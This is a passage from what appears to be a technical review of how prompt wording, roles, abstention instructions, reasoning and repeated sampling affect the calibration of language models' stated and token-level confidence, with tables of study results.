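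Unusual ranges caused more trouble. With a scale from 60 to 100, all six models did clearly worse, because they kept giving the same high numbers instead of using the whole range. Part of the drop may come from converting the reports to a scale from 0 to 1. A report of 95 becomes 0.95 on the ordinary scale but 0.875 on the 60-to-100 scale, which is below the study's cut-offs for high confidence. With a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's reports were clearly out of range, and most of the numbers were still multiples of five.

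No scale is best for every purpose. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which studied models that grade other models' replies, found better calibration on a scale of 0 to 100 than on one of 0 to 1. It did not test a scale of 0 to 20.

Asking a model to express its confidence in words may work better than asking for a number. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been unsure. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it had to choose a number up to 5. Phrases also had lower ECE than percentages in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, though that result depends on the number assigned to each phrase.

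Small changes in the wording of the request seem to matter less in recent closed models, although the evidence is thin. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; current version reports tests from August 2026) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 either to rate their confidence between 0 and 1 or to give a confidence score with the answer. The scores from the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 over 100 questions. Correlation ignores overall level, so one wording could still have produced scores 10 points higher throughout. Dai and Wang reversed the ends of the scale for GPT-5.2, which made its scores slightly less informative.

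### Playing a role

Many prompts begin by giving the model a role. Xu and colleagues found that their three models expressed more confidence when answering as an expert and less as a layman, though their accuracy was similar. Demographic roles also brought out stereotypes. The models expressed more confidence in an Asian role than in roles of other races, more in a middle-aged role than in a young or old one, and less as a woman than in roles with other gender identities.

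A consistent reasoner asked to imitate a layman should express less confidence and also give a layman's answers. These models changed their stated confidence but still answered with the same knowledge. An instruction to act as an expert could therefore raise stated confidence above a user's threshold without improving the answers.

Roles can also reduce overconfidence. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) asked models to judge the relevance of search results while playing different personalities. A highly neurotic role reduced overconfidence in every model tested except DeepSeek-v3, but it also lowered confidence in correct judgements. In Dai and Wang's test, giving GPT-5.2 the role of a well-calibrated forecaster made almost no difference to how well its confidence separated right from wrong answers. Newer models may respond less to roles, but one role on one benchmark is little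 evidence for that.

### Hedges and demands

How certain a user sounds may also affect the result. Zhou (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, inserted 50 expressions such as "I'm sure it's" and "I think it's" into questions. Accuracy was 7% lower with expressions of high certainty than with expressions of low certainty. In a popular training dataset, certain wording appeared more often in questions and uncertain wording more often in answers, so the models may have been following patterns in their training text. The study is old and measured accuracy, so it can't show whether a confident user makes a current model more confident.

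*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a small study by a high-school student, tested how demanding a straight answer with no qualifiers affects hedging. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 50 opinion questions and 50 factual ones. GPT-4o-mini then graded the hedging in every reply, including its own, from 0 to 4. On opinion questions, the average grade was 2.38 when the prompt invited caveats, 1.59 with no added text and 0.43 with the demand.

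The models mostly did as the user asked, so the missing hedges don't show that their probabilities changed. Anyone who measures confidence from words like "probably" would still record a large increase. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one ethical question firmly, then added that its firmness had been misleading.

### Permission not to answer

A prompt can also invite the model to decline to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first gave GPT-4o and three open models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no way to abstain. They then repeated the questions, this time allowing the models to abstain and warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. Token confidence from the first round predicted which questions a model would later decline.

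Stated confidence, requested in a separate prompt, was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. It still helped predict abstention in all four models after token confidence was taken into account. Asking for confidence therefore seems to bring out some information that the answer probabilities lack, even if the stated numbers are badly scaled.

Instructions to abstain affect some models far more than others. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told models to reply "I don't know" when unsure. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of PopQA questions without this instruction and 29% with it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's share fell from almost 100% to 70%, and Llama 3 8B's from 96% to 0.2%. The phrase "when unsure" sets no threshold, so each model applies its own.

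Zong and colleagues tried to set one by announcing points: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. A reasoner that wants the most points should answer when its probability p of being right satisfies

p − (1 − p) > 0.4,

which means p above 0.7. The full prompt combined these points with a request for confidence and some principles about honesty, and GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions. When the researchers left out the points, it answered 76%, and the ECE of its stated confidence on the questions it answered rose from 0.15 to 0.21. The announced points thus affected calibration as well as the decision to answer.

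However, GPT-5 mini did not choose when to abstain in a way that would maximize its score. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have led it to answer only when it was more than 99% sure, but it abstained on about 48% of the questions it would have got wrong at both penalties. In another version, abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, so abstaining was always the better choice. The model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

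## Instructions to reason before answering

A prompt can tell a model to work through a problem before it answers, usually with some version of "think step by step". Developers have trained many current models to write out reasoning without being told to, and users can adjust its length through an effort setting or a token limit. In both cases the model generates its answer after the reasoning, so the answer's token probability measures how likely that answer is given both the prompt and the reasoning.

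### One line of reasoning or all of them

Write r for the reasoning and a for the answer. When the model reaches its answer, the probability it computes is p(a | x, r), which depends on the reasoning it happened to write. The overall probability of the answer is an average over every line of reasoning the model might have written:

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) p(a | x, r).

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses this sum and distinguishes it from the probability of an answer given with no reasoning at all.

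Suppose 60% of reasoning runs lead to A and 40% to B, and each run gives its own conclusion a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. Someone who runs the model once and reads the final token's probability sees 0.99 for whichever answer that run reached. The overall probability of A is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.6. The entropy is 0.08 bits within each run and 0.97 bits for the overall distribution. The remaining 0.89 bits come from differences between lines of reasoning, just as between-prompt uncertainty comes from differences between wordings.

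A probability of 0.99 is fine as a prediction of the next token, since "A" is nearly certain to follow an argument for A. But it can't be the chance of being right in every run, because A and B can't both be correct. At least 40% of the runs are wrong, so the average confidence is at least 39 percentage points too high.

A model's confidence can still properly change as it reasons. *CALIBER* distinguishes the probability that a model will solve a question, estimated from the question alone, from the probability that a particular answer is correct, estimated after seeing its reasoning. If the first estimate is 0.6, the second should be higher when the reasoning is sound and lower when it has a visible gap. For a consistent reasoner, though, the second estimates must average 0.6 across runs, so they cannot all be 0.99.

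*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the answer probabilities at each point in the reasoning as an average over all the ways the reasoning could continue. In the example, the probability of A starts near 0.6 and ends at 0.99 or 0.01. The change can be sudden. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) rescaled confidence in the final answer so that 0 is its level without reasoning and 1 is its level after all of the reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, most values were close to 0 or 1, and in most runs a single sentence moved the value from near 0 to near 1. Gemma-4-26B-A4B often settled on its answer after only 13% to 23% of its reasoning.

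### More confident, including when wrong

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning first. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter.

Average confidence rose with reasoning in all seven models, and it rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. This difference is partly a ceiling effect, because right answers started with higher confidence and had less room to rise. The ECE figures are more informative, especially for questions where both prompts led to the same answer.

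| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoned | Same answer, direct | Same answer, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

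When a model gives the same answers under both prompts, its accuracy is identical, so the higher ECE must come from the confidence scores. Over all questions, ECE fell for the two GPT-4o models, presumably because reasoning raised their accuracy by more than their confidence. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning lowered accuracy or barely changed it, while confidence in wrong answers rose considerably.

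In one example, a model had to pick the option that is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its reasoning wrongly listed a slow heartbeat as a symptom, but it still picked slow heartbeat, which was the correct answer. Its confidence was about 10 points higher than without the reasoning, even though the reasoning had argued against that answer. In another example, the final probability was 94% after a coherent but mistaken argument, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning, so it still gives some information about whether the reasoning was correct.

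All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of them was trained to reason at length.

### Hiding the answer in the reasoning

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested whether the conclusion in the reasoning causes the inflated confidence. They used open vision-language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 1 if discarding the least confident answers removes errors as fast as possible, and 0 if it works no better than discarding answers at random. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures.

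| Confidence score | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| The model's yes-or-no check of its answer | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten runs | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Accuracy rose from 64% to 70% with the prompt and to 80% with the trained version, while the answer's token probability became almost useless for finding errors.

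The researchers then took 3,900 answers to another set of picture questions, blanked out every mention of the final answer in the reasoning, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 measured without reasoning. Blanking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is good evidence that the model's confidence came largely from the answer already appearing in its reasoning. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length was not the cause.

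In Welch and colleagues' results, the ratio for agreement among runs fell from 0.53 to 0.26 on photographs of pet breeds, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy. This is an exception to their claim that agreement is robust.

### Models trained to reason

Stated confidence often improves with reasoning. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning versions built on the same 32-billion-parameter models. In 33 of 36 pairings of model and dataset, the reasoning model had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The count may be slightly inflated, because the main results for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical to three decimals, which looks like a copying error.

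Higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. On a set of unambiguous search questions, GLM-Z1 was right less often than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.21 against 0.25) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

Considering alternatives while reasoning seems to matter most for calibration. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to go straight to the answer without backtracking. ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.04 to 0.16, about the same as with no reasoning. Removing phrases like "I think" and "maybe" raised ECE to 0.11 but improved AUROC, so the hedges affected the level of confidence more than how well it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones.

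A prompt can produce the same benefit in an ordinary model. When the prompt included three examples of this slower reasoning, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.15 to 0.03, and the other two ordinary models also improved.

These results are compatible with Fu and colleagues' because the two studies measure confidence differently. One asks the model to state its confidence after reasoning, and that number can reflect an alternative rejected earlier in the reasoning. The other uses the probability of the answer token, which depends mostly on the conclusion just before it.

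The evidence on factual questions is less consistent. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated on reasoning-heavy tasks, but small models fine-tuned on examples of reasoning were often worse calibrated than ordinary ones on factual tasks. Open reasoning models also gave fewer "I don't know" replies.

### Longer reasoning

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. On GPQA, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy barely improved and ECE rose by much more than accuracy did. On questions that a model got wrong at every level, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. ECE equals average confidence when every answer is wrong, so both models' confidence in their wrong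 answers had increased.

Results for newer models are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models for an answer and a probability on 200 private multiple-choice questions. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. Because the Brier score also reflects accuracy, the initial improvement may come partly from better answers.

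*Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving each problem. The later estimates were often better, but on logic problems Claude's ECE worsened from 0.34 to 0.47 and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Reasoning ought to help on these problems, so poor confidence estimates aren't limited to cases where the model lacks facts.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reached the most negative conclusion, that larger token budgets made Gemini 2.5 Flash steadily more overconfident. But the model's task was to guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to statements in published reports, so it was overestimating the scientists' confidence, not the accuracy of its own answers. Access to search raised accuracy to 88%, from 45% at the best token budget, but the model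 may have looked up the labels, since the reports are public and print them beside the statements.

Longer reasoning alone seems to do little for calibration. When Yoon and colleagues extended models' reasoning by appending "Wait," calibration did not reliably improve. Longer reasoning mostly helps calibration when it also corrects answers.

### Choosing what to measure

| Method | Cost | Known failure |
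|---|---|---|
| Read the probability of the final answer | One run, but the provider must reveal token probabilities | Reflects the conclusion the run has already reached |
| Compare the answers of several full runs | One full reasoning run per sample | Coarse with few runs, and blind to errors that every run repeats |
| Ask for confidence after the reasoning | One run and a few more tokens | Often too high, especially on hard questions |

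Sampling several runs comes closest to measuring the overall answer probability. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) explains majority voting as an estimate of which answers many lines of reasoning support. As with entropy, two samples are too few, since in the 60/40 example they give the same answer 52% of the time.

Scoring an answer by the share of ten further samples that agree with it works fairly well. When Tao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B, ECE was 0.08 and AUROC 0.82, compared with 0.23 and 0.69 when the model stated its confidence as a number. Token confidence had an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.69, but it was measured over the whole response, so this result does not test the final token alone.

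For models that reason at length, each extra run takes a lot of compute. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* allowed up to 60,000 tokens per run, or 480,000 for eight. It tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 17 tasks. The combined score is the plain average of the share of runs that gave the most common answer and the mean confidence stated in those runs. The table gives AUROC.

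| Score | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, eight runs | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement, two runs | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement, eight runs | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Combined, two runs | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Combined, eight runs | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Combining both signals over two runs worked better than using either signal alone over eight. For a closed model that hides its token probabilities, this looks like the best trade-off between performance and number of runs among the options here, though nobody in these studies tested it on such a model. The combined score is not a probability, so a user would have to set its threshold using answers checked for correctness and generated at the same reasoning effort the system will use.

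Researchers can also use a second run to critique the first. Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of the model the reasoning from the first run, asked it to look for flaws, and had it state its confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, particularly on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.
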